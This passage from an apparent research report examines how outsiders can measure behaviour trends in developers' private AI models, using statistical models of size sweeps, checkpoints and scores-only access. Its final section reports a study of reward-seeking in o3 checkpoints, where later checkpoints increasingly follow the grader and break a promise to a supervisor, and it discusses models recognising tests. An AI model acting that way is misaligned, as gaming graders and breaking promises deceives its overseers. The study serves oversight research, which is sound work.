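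Later models reversed many of these trends. Researchers at Google ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained with about five times as much compute as the largest models in the contest. Performance kept falling with scale on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 answered every Hindsight Neglect question correctly. Extrapolating the contest's results in a straight line would therefore have given the wrong direction for the next generation on most of the tasks, even though the developers had supplied proper model series.

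The contest is good evidence that developers can run outsiders' tests on private models, but weaker evidence that they would do so for behaviours that could embarrass them. The tasks were short and easy to score automatically, and a bad result reflected on language models in general rather than on a product. Entrants were also looking specifically for tasks on which larger models do worse, so the 11 winners don't show how common such tasks are.

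### Reviewing a developer's method

In a methodology review, the developer designs and runs the experiment, and outsiders criticise it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune the models until they became highly capable in biology or cyberattacks, so it tried this itself. Over several weeks it gave outside assessors transcripts and details of the fine-tuning. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it rejected the others.

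OpenAI chose a review because few outside organisations have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such an experiment. The same reasoning applies to size sweeps, since outsiders could not afford to train one at the scale of a flagship. But a review alone would let the developer choose which behaviours to measure. In a trend study, outsiders could both write the tests and review how the developer ran them.

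Such a study would need different contract terms. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes unreleased model snapshots, their outputs, and whatever an assessor discovers by using them. This restriction is temporary for a flagship model tested shortly before launch. But a small pilot model or a mid-training snapshot may never be released, so its scores would stay confidential unless OpenAI approved publication in writing.

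### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement across its own models that outsiders had never seen. In the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plots how well successive base models predict text that they did not see in training. The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

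On the test set, which comes from OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. The typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

The plot covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, with the date on the horizontal axis. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) praised the release as rare transparency but wished the axis showed training compute. OpenAI gives neither compute nor model sizes, so outsiders can't calculate how the plotted results change with scale. The models also differ in training recipe, so the plot has the same problem as the comparison of flagships A and B.

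The post contains no safety measurements either. Pachocki expects models' awareness of evaluation and training to increase further as log-perplexity approaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not report how often any of the plotted models recognised a test. OpenAI could run an outside test on the finished versions of the same models and publish each model's rate next to its log-perplexity.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports concerns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. He also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them must have come from post-training, which log-perplexity does not capture.

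To measure how much perplexity misses, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted a linear model to predict the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their base models' perplexity and their release dates. At constant perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Perplexity is therefore an incomplete substitute for compute in a study of finished assistants. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

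Still, the release weakens the argument that developers cannot publish anything of this kind. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that frontier companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, and OpenAI acknowledged that rivals would get a clearer view of its position. It decided that shared safety measures were more important. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its own base model, MAI-2, which it had run on OpenAI's test set with permission. The models use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access a special case, thezvi reports, but it was a small scores-only study in which one organisation supplied the test, another ran it on a private model, and the public saw only the score.

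### Making the scores trustworthy

Outside researchers who receive only scores have to trust that the developer returned all of them. Preregistration would help. Before the developer runs the tests, the researchers would publish a plan that lists the behaviours to be tested, the scoring method, the analysis and a date for releasing every result. Readers could then at least notice a missing score and ask why it is missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

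The plan should also specify which models will be tested, because a developer usually has several candidates at each size. Suppose that in the invented five-model sweep, where the rate rises from 5% to 25%, the developer has another snapshot of the largest model with a rate of 18%. Testing that snapshot instead lowers the fitted slope from 5 points to 3.6, even though every score is accurate. The developer's staff might choose the better-behaved snapshot in good faith, because they think it is more representative.

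Leaked test items are a smaller problem for a trend study than for a recurring safety test. If the developer freezes all the models before receiving the test, those models cannot learn from it, but the next generation can, whether engineers train on the items deliberately or a copy ends up in the training data by accident. To check for leaks, researchers can hold back some items until they test the next generation. If its failure rate is 5% on the old items but 20% on the new ones, the old items have probably leaked.

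Outsiders also cannot tell from a score which model produced it. They can check the flagship by running part of the test through the public API and comparing the results, allowing for any filters on the commercial product. To check internal models, they could visit the developer and rerun some of the tests. If the developer has replaced one of the five models and the visitors check two at random, they have a 40% chance of picking the replacement. They would also need a way to recognise it, such as a score that does not match.

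Secure computing could provide that. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each model file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The researchers encrypt their test so that only a protected processor can read it, which hides the questions from the developer. The processor loads each model, calculates its fingerprint, runs the test and signs the scores together with the fingerprint, without revealing the model to the researchers. Some current data-centre chips have such protected modes, but setting them up for a flagship model that runs across many chips would take much more engineering than sending the developer a file of questions.

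A matching fingerprint proves that the scores came from a particular file, but not that the developer trained that file using the recipe it claims. Somebody would have to inspect the training records to confirm the recipe, and an embedded assessor could do this without making the records public.

Researchers would also lose the chance to explore. A rate of 25% could reflect a real behaviour or a scoring program that counts every use of the word "test". Researchers need to read some of the conversations to tell which, and 50 from each model would often be enough to find an obvious error. For a five-model sweep, the developer would share 250 conversations, far too few to be useful for distillation. Each new idea would still require more work from the developer's staff. A scores-only study is best suited to tests that researchers have already refined on public models.

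## How much statistical precision each kind of access adds

Private scores are worth negotiating for only if researchers can use them to resolve something that public models leave uncertain. A size sweep is very good for measuring how much a behaviour in one developer's models depends on scale, but much less useful for forecasting what the next flagship will do. A simple statistical model shows why. Its inputs are invented, but published experiments on repeated training runs and model families give some idea of which inputs are realistic.

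### A model of scores

Let a model's score be the percentage of test conversations in which it shows some behaviour, such as remarking that it is being tested. Suppose that

score = developer level + slope × log10(training compute) + recipe shift + noise

The developer level is a constant for each company. The recipe shift is the amount that one generation's data and training methods add or subtract. Each flagship has its own recipe shift, while all the models in a sweep share one. Noise comes from random variation between training runs and from the limited number of test conversations.

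The standard deviation (SD) measures how far scores typically lie from their average. Its square is the variance, and the variances of independent sources add up. In the example, recipe shifts have an SD of about 9.5 points (variance 91) and noise has an SD of 3 (variance 9), so flagships scatter around their developer's line with a variance of 100 and an SD of 10. In a sweep, the recipe shift moves every score by the same amount, so only the noise makes the models scatter.

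Five developers have each released four flagships, and each flagship used about 3.2 times as much compute as the one before (half a tenfold step). A sweep consists of six models spaced evenly over three tenfold steps of compute, and the largest is the developer's latest flagship. Slopes differ between developers with a standard deviation (usually called τ, or tau) of 4 points per tenfold increase in compute.

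### One developer's slope

Write x for log10(training compute) and x̄ for its average over the models. The usual method of fitting a line, least squares, gives

estimated slope = Σ(x − x̄) × score ÷ Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)²

Anything that is the same for all the models drops out of the sum, because the distances from x̄ add up to zero. What remains is the true slope plus a weighted sum of the models' deviations from the line. If those deviations are independent and each has variance σ², then

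variance of the estimated slope = σ² ÷ Sxx

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the SD of an estimate. The four flagships are at x = 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, measured from the first, so Sxx is 1.25 and the standard error is 10 ÷ √1.25 = 8.9 points. For the sweep, Sxx is 6.3 and the standard error is 3 ÷ √6.3 = 1.2 points.

The sweep is therefore about 7.5 times as precise. Removing the recipe shifts contributes a factor of 3.3, and having more models over a wider range contributes a factor of 2.2. If the developer leaves out its flagship to protect its scaling curve, the standard error rises only to 1.6.

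This precision matters most for explaining a change that has already happened. If a sweep gave a slope of 5, researchers would attribute 5 of the 15 points between the invented flagships A and B to scale, give or take 1.2. With the flagship record alone, the margin would be 8.9 points, and they could not rule out either scale or the recipe as the sole cause of the difference.

### The average slope across developers

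Regulators may care less about one company than about whether a behaviour grows with scale in general. For that they need the average slope over J developers. Each developer's estimated slope differs from the true average because its own slope differs (variance τ²) and because of estimation error (variance σ² ÷ Sxx):

variance of the average slope = (τ² + σ² ÷ Sxx) ÷ J

| Evidence | Standard error of the average slope |
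|---|---|
| Flagship records of five developers | 4.4 |
| One developer's sweep | 4.2 |
| Sweeps from five developers | 1.9 |
| Perfect knowledge of five developers' slopes | 1.8 |

One sweep is hardly better than five public records, because a very precise slope for one developer gives little information about the other four. Five sweeps come close to the floor of 1.8, so improving precision much further would require more developers rather than more models in each sweep.

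An open-weight model family whose members share a recipe is itself a short size sweep, and researchers can use it without asking permission. Suppose ten public families each have four sizes, half an order of magnitude apart, with the same noise SD of 3. The standard error of each slope is 2.7, and that of their average is √((16 + 7.2) ÷ 10) = 1.5, which is more precise than the average from five private sweeps.

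The average slope comes from public families. If closed developers' slopes come from the same distribution, this average predicts any one of them with an error SD of 4.3, and adding that developer's own flagship record reduces the error to 3.9. A sweep then reduces it from 3.9 to 1.2, a much smaller gain than from 8.9 to 1.2. If closed developers' slopes are systematically different, perhaps because of their private RL data, the public average is biased, and the size of that bias can't be measured by adding more public families.

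### Forecasting the next flagship

Even someone who knew a developer's level and slope exactly would not know the next recipe's shift or the noise in the next score. The SD of the forecast error therefore cannot fall below 10. For a line through n past flagships,

forecast variance = σ² × (1 + 1/n + d² ÷ Sxx)

where d is the distance on the x axis from the average past flagship to the next one. Here d is 1.25, so the variance is 100 × (1 + 0.25 + 1.25) = 250, and the SD is 15.8.

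With the sweep alone, the forecast for the next flagship has a standard error of 14.1. All the sweep's models share the latest recipe's shift, so extrapolating from them builds that shift into the forecast, but the next flagship will have a different one. The latest recipe's shift contributes 91 to the variance, the next flagship contributes 100, and errors in the fitted line contribute only 7.

Using both sources gives a more precise forecast than using either alone. The forecaster estimates the slope from the sweep and the level from all four flagships, whose recipe shifts partly cancel. The forecast variance is the sum of 100 for the next flagship, 25 for the level and 3.6 for errors involving the slope, so the SD is 11.3.

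| Evidence | Error SD, next flagship | Error SD, two tenfold steps beyond the latest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's four flagships | 15.8 | 27.0 |
| Its sweep | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| Its flagships and ten public families | 12.2 | 15.4 |
| Its flagships and its sweep | 11.3 | 11.8 |
| Level and slope known exactly | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Someone who already uses public model families gains less than a point from the sweep when forecasting the next flagship. The gain is larger for more distant forecasts, because an error in the slope affects them more, but the slope itself is also more likely to have changed.

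These figures assume that each recipe's shift is independent of the previous recipe's. Developers usually modify an existing recipe, so some of its shift probably persists. If each recipe kept all of the previous recipe's shift and added a change with an SD of 10, the latest recipe would be the right starting point, and a forecast of the next flagship from the sweep alone would have an error SD of 10.8.

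To do much better, outsiders would need evidence about the next recipe, which developers may already have from small pilot models. A six-model sweep built to that recipe, ending one tenfold step below the planned flagship, would cut the error SD to 4.4 if the trend stayed straight. *DataDecide* provides some evidence that small models can show how recipes compare: the ranking of data recipes at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, matched their ranking at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. But pilot models that never went through RL or safety training could not show what those stages add. A rival would also value this sweep more than any other.

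### The smallest slope a study could detect

A study has 80% power for a given slope if it would give a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, in four out of five repetitions. If researchers know the noise from other work, the smallest slope they can detect with that power is 2.8 standard errors. With few models, they usually have to estimate the noise from how far those models scatter around the fitted line, and the smallest detectable slope rises to 3.8 standard errors with six models, 5.7 with four and 16 with three.

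| Evidence | Standard error | Smallest detectable slope, variation known | Smallest detectable slope, variation estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's four flagships | 8.9 | 25 | 51 |
| One six-model sweep | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Top three models of that sweep | 3.5 | 9.9 | 58 |
| Average over five flagship records | 4.4 | 12 | 16 |
| Average over five sweeps | 1.9 | 5.2 | 7.0 |

A slope of 51 points per tenfold step would mean that the behaviour rose by 76 points over the four flagships, which would be obvious without a statistical test. If the true slope is 5 points, the sweep has an 87% chance of producing a significant result, but the flagship record has only a 6% chance, barely above the 5% chance when there is no trend. So a finding of "no significant trend" across one company's public models provides almost no reassurance.

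In the three-model case, a separate estimate of the noise reduces the detectable slope from 58 to 9.9 without adding a model to the fit. The direct way to get that estimate is to train the same model several times, which takes a lot of compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that needs less. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, varying the random starting parameters in ten and the order of the training data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the spread between the last few checkpoints of one run closely tracked the spread between runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 (where 1 is a perfect match).

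Outsiders could thus use a few late snapshots of one model to identify which tests are noisy. This is a modest use for checkpoints, but the snapshots can be nearly identical to the released model, so they reveal less than a full series would. However, the evidence comes from capability benchmarks during pretraining, and a close correlation does not mean the two spreads are equal.

### How noisy training runs are

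The sweep's standard error is proportional to the noise SD, for which 3 is an invented value. Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured this kind of noise in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) by training ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting parameters. The SD of the final scores ranged from 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, to 2.04 on COPA, which has 100. The median SD across ten benchmarks was about 0.5, which would reduce the sweep's standard error from 1.2 to 0.2.

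Those were base models taking capability tests, and further training seems to add more variation. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to judge when to refuse, and compared pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed. The largest difference was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers, but 8 points in the rate of needless refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The usual SD for needless refusals must be below 6 points, because a typical difference of 8 points between two runs would imply an SD of nearly 6, and this was the largest of many differences.

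In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied across fine-tuning runs by about twice the ±3.4 points of uncertainty due to the limited number of test questions. If both figures are 95% ranges, the standard deviation across runs is 3 to 4 points. A standard deviation of 3 therefore looks too high for base models on large benchmarks and about right, or slightly too low, for models with further training.

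Luck may also account for more of the total variation than the example assumes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models and attributed 49% of the variance in one safety measure to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. In the worked example, recipes account for 91%. If a flagship's variance of 100 split in the paper's proportions, the noise SD would be 7.1 and the sweep's standard error 2.8. But the paper's recipes differed only in their pretraining data, while successive flagships also differ in architecture, RL and safety training, so recipes probably account for a larger share of the variance among flagships.

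Researchers can reduce only part of the noise themselves. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models on small mathematics tests, sampling the answers with 20 different random seeds, and found that scores had SDs of 5 to 15 points. Large tests remove most of this sampling noise. With 1,000 conversations and a rate of 25%, sampling contributes an SD of 1.4 points. Using 10,000 conversations would reduce the total noise in the worked example only from 3 points to 2.7, because the rest comes from the training run.

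### Occasional bad runs

Standard errors are also misleading if a few training runs go badly wrong. Estimates of how much loss varies between seeds differ widely. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027, which is about 0.1% if the loss is around 3. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, put the variation at up to 4%. Both estimates could be right if most runs end with nearly the same loss and a few end with a very different one.

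van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found roughly that. They added 45 training runs to the public Pythia suite, so that each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, had ten runs with different starting parameters and data order. Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs of the same size. The exceptions were two runs at 410 million parameters, the largest size, whose loss spiked during training and whose scores fell well below the others. Measures of gender bias varied much more than accuracy did, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than to real differences in bias. Safety researchers, who often use new and small tests, should expect the same difficulty.

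A bad run distorts the estimated slope most when it falls at the end of a sweep. In the six-model example, a score 10 points too low at the largest size reduces the estimated slope by 2.4 points, twice the standard error. A checkpoint series could give some warning, because the two unstable Pythia runs showed unusual patterns in their parameters long before their scores dropped. To see such patterns, outsiders would need parameter statistics, which ordinary query access does not provide.

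Choshen and colleagues assembled results from 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from model size and training data. They recommend using at least five models for a fit and suggest that several small ones can be more useful than one large one, because a single atypical model can spoil the fit. They could not identify the atypical model by leaving out one model at a time. They also prefer training more sizes to repeating the same size, since each new size helps average out random variation between runs and adds information about the trend.

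### How much slopes differ between developers

Whether researchers can learn anything about other companies from one sweep depends on τ. In the worked example, one sweep gives more information about the average slope than five public records do only if τ is below about 4.3.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) presents scores for several open-weight model families on a test of factual knowledge in 91 languages. These scores allow a rough estimate of the precision each kind of access adds. The slopes in the table are calculated from the models' average scores on questions in the original languages.

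| Family | Sizes (billion parameters) | Accuracy (%) | Points per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 34.7, 54.5 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 45.1, 55.6, 59.9 | 18 |
| Aya Expanse | 8, 32 | 39.4, 48.0 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 | 8, 14, 32 | 54.5, 57.3, 58.6 | 7 |
| Apertus | 8, 70 | 38.0, 38.5 | 0.5 |

The five families' slopes have an SD of 8.4. If each score has a noise SD of 3, the spread left after removing noise (τ) is about 6. Both are well above the made-up value of 4. If τ is 6, the standard error of the average slope would be 6.1 from one sweep and 4.8 from five flagship records, so the sweep would estimate the industry average less precisely. An SD calculated from five families is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, but one sweep can't provide any estimate of τ.

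A study closer to safety found a similar pattern. Developers use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect things like harmful requests. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families and measured how the error fell as the models grew. For seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the error in judging whether a statement was true followed

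error = 0.15 × size^(−0.22)

with size in billions of parameters and a standard error of 0.02 on the exponent. A tenfold increase in size therefore removes about 40% of the error. In the other families it removes between 21% (Ministral-3) and 60% (Qwen3.5). The five exponents have an SD of about 0.12, six times the standard error from the Qwen2.5 sweep. As in the invented example, a good sweep fixes its own family's slope far more tightly than it constrains anyone else's.

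Laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the probe error of the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. This is the best published evidence that a size sweep can support a forecast about safety, at least within one family. However, the probes measure how easily a classifier can read a property from a model, not how often the model misbehaves, and all the models tested were base models.

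Some researchers hope to avoid needing a sweep from every developer. *Sloth* (2024) pools families much as Ruan and colleagues do. It uses a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, to predict scores on 12 benchmarks without needing several trained sizes in every family. In the terms of the worked example, a good capability measure on the x axis reduces τ, though less for behaviours that recipes affect directly.

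Choshen and colleagues found that the constants in their scaling laws differed dramatically between model families, yet borrowing the effect of model size from another family sometimes worked very well. They predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter one, with an error below 1%. The same method gave errors between 15% and 37% for OPT, an older Meta family whose largest model has 175 billion parameters.

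An analysis of pooled models should let each family have its own line, whatever the x axis. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates each family's level and slope along with the overall trend. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ignoring differences between families can make predictions less accurate. Ignoring them can also make the predictions look too certain, because ten models from one family provide less information about the average slope than ten from different families.

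With enough models, researchers can still answer some questions precisely using public data. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested how well 18 open models plan tasks for robots. As the models grew, the safety of their plans improved only 0.45 times as fast as the feasibility (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55). Comparing two measures on the same models probably makes the estimate more precise, because some of the differences between model families affect both measures and cancel out in the ratio. If the calculation treated models from the same family as independent, the true interval is wider, but probably not wide enough to include equal rates of improvement.

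### When the trend is not a straight line

Suppose only the three largest models in the sweep show the behaviour. The three smallest then score zero whatever the trend is, so they don't help estimate it. Using only the largest three reduces Sxx from 6.3 to 0.72 and raises the standard error from 1.2 to 3.5. This may be the normal case, because small models often lack advanced behaviours.

A possible remedy is to make the test easier for small models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of help with benchmark questions, fits one formula to compute and hint level together, and then sets the hint level to zero to predict how larger models will do without help. The formula fitted the data well. To apply this method to evaluation awareness, researchers could add obvious clues that a conversation is a test, but they would have to show that noticing obvious clues and noticing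 subtle ones depend on the same ability.

Noise can also be much larger near the point where a behaviour appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on tasks such as addition and found that, at many sizes, scores fell into a high group and a low group depending on the random seed. If half the runs at some size score 5% and the other half 40%, the SD is 17.5 percentage points, not 3. With one run per size, the same trend can look smooth or sudden by chance.

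*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could completely change the shape of the trend.

Researchers can allow for a bend by fitting a curve, but they lose most of the precision that made the sweep attractive. In the six-model example, the slope at the flagship's end of a quadratic curve has a standard error of 4.3. That is no more precise than the estimate from ten public families, whose standard error is also calculated by assuming a straight line. Putting three models at each end of the range would reduce the straight-line standard error to 0.8, but researchers could not then detect a bend between the two ends.

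A slope measured within one sweep may also not hold across generations. In Keough (2026), *The Granularity Gap*, Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model, Pro, was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the 3.0 models the order reversed, with 1.46 for Pro and 1.53 for Flash. The study is weak evidence by itself, since a Gemini model did the scoring and outsiders do not know whether Pro and Flash share a recipe. But Wu and Wei's results also suggest that the effect of size can change between generations from one developer. A tenfold increase in size removed about 40% of the probe error in Qwen2.5 and 60% in the newer Qwen3.5.

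### Snapshots from one training run

Twenty checkpoints sound like more evidence than six models, but they mostly repeat each other. If every pair of them has correlation ρ in its deviations from the developer's line, then for estimating the level they are worth

effective number of models = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, 20 checkpoints give as much statistical precision as 20 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.2, independent models. An infinite number would give as much as 1.25. All the checkpoints share the same recipe shift, so saving more of them cannot average it out. A correlation of 0.8 slightly overstates the precision, because the recipe shift alone accounts for 91% of the variance in the worked example.

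The shared shift does not affect estimates of change during the run, because it raises or lowers all the snapshots together and cancels out of the within-run slope, as it does in a sweep. If each snapshot's total SD is 10 and the correlation is 0.8, the part that does not cancel has an SD of 10 × √0.2 = 4.5. Twenty evenly spaced snapshots then measure a steady change from the beginning to the end of the run with a standard error of 3.3 points. The error would be larger if neighbouring snapshots resembled each other more than distant ones, as they probably do.

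A precise estimate of how a behaviour changes over training time would help an auditor who wants to know whether it grew during RL. It would help a trend researcher less, because it doesn't show how the behaviour changes with model size or across generations.

Choshen and colleagues found checkpoints more useful. Their predictions of a larger model's loss improved greatly when they included snapshots from all of training except roughly the first 10 billion tokens. This does not contradict the less favourable result, because their formula has separate terms for model size and training data, and snapshots help estimate the data term. They also had several model sizes to combine with the snapshots. Finally, loss falls fairly steadily during pretraining, whereas a behaviour that RL creates and safety training then suppresses has no such simple relation to the amount of training.

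They ask developers to publish losses and test scores from several checkpoints even when they cannot release the models. Such a table would be most useful for trend research if it covered a whole sweep. Averaging the scores from each model's last few checkpoints would remove some short-term fluctuation, and Heineman and colleagues found that this consistently improved predictions, but it would not remove chance differences between full training runs.

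### Before and after safety training

A pre-safety-training model offers a different statistical advantage, because it comes with a natural partner. To learn what safety training usually does to a behaviour, researchers could compare released models with unrelated models from before safety training. If each score has an SD of 10, the difference between two unrelated models has an SD of 10 × √2 = 14.1. Comparing two versions of the same model removes whatever they have in common:

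SD of the difference = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation (SD) falls to 6.3. The 0.8 is a guess, because no published work measures this correlation for safety-relevant behaviour in closed flagship models. The SD would be 10 at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.2 at 0.95.

If five developers each provided one matched pair, the standard error of the average effect would be 6.3 ÷ √5 = 2.8 points, and a study could detect an average change of about 11 points with 80% power. With five unmatched pairs, the change would have to be about 24 points. Safety training lowered the invented flagship B's rate by 15 points. A study would probably detect an average effect of that size with five matched pairs, but probably not with five unmatched ones.

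Researchers studying one particular model don't need to average over developers. With 1,000 conversations for each version of B, the 15-point drop has a standard error of about 2 points, so one pair is enough to tell whether this model's behaviour changed. The developer has to provide only two models instead of six or twenty, but researchers can't estimate a slope from them.

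## What checkpoint access has revealed so far

Most of the published evidence from a developer's checkpoint series comes from a single training run. OpenAI and Apollo Research studied snapshots from the capability-focused RL stage of o3 and published three pieces of work on them between September 2025 and July 2026. The most thorough, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tests whether the model tries to please whatever scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

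### Two reasons for the same good behaviour

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts names, and a grader runs a few tests on the code. One model writes working code because the user wants it, while another writes the same code because it expects the grader to reward it. Both pass, so a researcher cannot distinguish the models by their scores or their code. The difference shows only when the grader is absent or rewards something the developer did not intend.

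Højmark and colleagues call the second model reward-seeking, meaning that it has some idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the scoring program in training, the scorer of a later test, or a monitor of the released model. The definition covers models that seek approval either for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

Reading a model's chain of thought is an unreliable way to find out whether it is acting on a belief about the grader, because it can do so without writing the belief down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can also fail, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one example the researchers hand-picked, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, recognised the test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style rather than the grader's.

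The team therefore changed what the models believed by training them on invented documents. For each claim the team wanted the models to believe, a language model wrote about 4,600 memos, news articles, papers and other texts set in a world where the claim was true, totalling roughly 10 million tokens. A typical claim was that OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to Python code that builds lists with comprehensions (a compact one-line form) than to code that uses loops. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so the models being trained had no behaviour to imitate.

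The first version of this method failed. The team trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

To solve this, the researchers trained two copies of the model in which the grader and users had conflicting preferences. One copy learned that the grader favors comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learned the reverse.

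grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the user wants them

If one copy writes comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the other in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points and the model follows the grader. If both write them in 60%, the gap is zero.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The team plausibly attributes this to weak training of that model, but the method may also favour the grader slightly. If that bias is constant, it would cancel out when researchers compare two checkpoints.

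### Four checkpoints from o3

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, none of which had been through safety training. It fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. The 144 fine-tuning runs used nearly 3 billion tokens in total. OpenAI's lead researcher on the project did most of the training.

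The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to anyone the documents described.

The increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the probability that the gap between grader and user had grown was only 17%. In the ten task sets the team added later, this probability was above 95% for 20 of the 30 comparisons. These probabilities account for random variation in the sampled answers, but not in the fine-tuning or the original RL run.

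A harder explanation to dismiss is that the late checkpoint simply recalled the documents better. Among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning on the ten added tasks, it mentioned the documents' content about 11% of the time, against 1% for the early checkpoint. When the team repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled the documents correctly, the average gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of those ten tasks. Better recall probably explains part of the increase, though the evidence suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

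### Keeping a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task the model can finish its work only by using a file-editing tool. The tool requires administrator rights, and to get them the model must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

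| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew by 62 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points from the limited number of attempts. Each percentage comes from a single fine-tuned copy, but chance in the fine-tuning is unlikely to explain a difference this large. When the team repeated one of its coding-style settings five times on a smaller open model, the results fell within 4 to 6 points of each other, although the five training sets shared most of their documents, which may have reduced the variation. A second test, in which the model is pressured to falsify safety records, showed the same pattern.

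The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty changed much more. It became mostly honest, even though its documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership preferred completion. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they discuss honesty so much.

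The study also suggests that trend research can require more than the ability to send prompts. In separate experiments without the invented documents, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. An outsider who could only prompt them might have concluded that little had changed between them. The comparison is rough because these tests differ from the ones with the documents. Prompting is enough to count how often a model mentions a test, but the study's result depended on permission to fine-tune unreleased checkpoints.

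### What outsiders could have done alone

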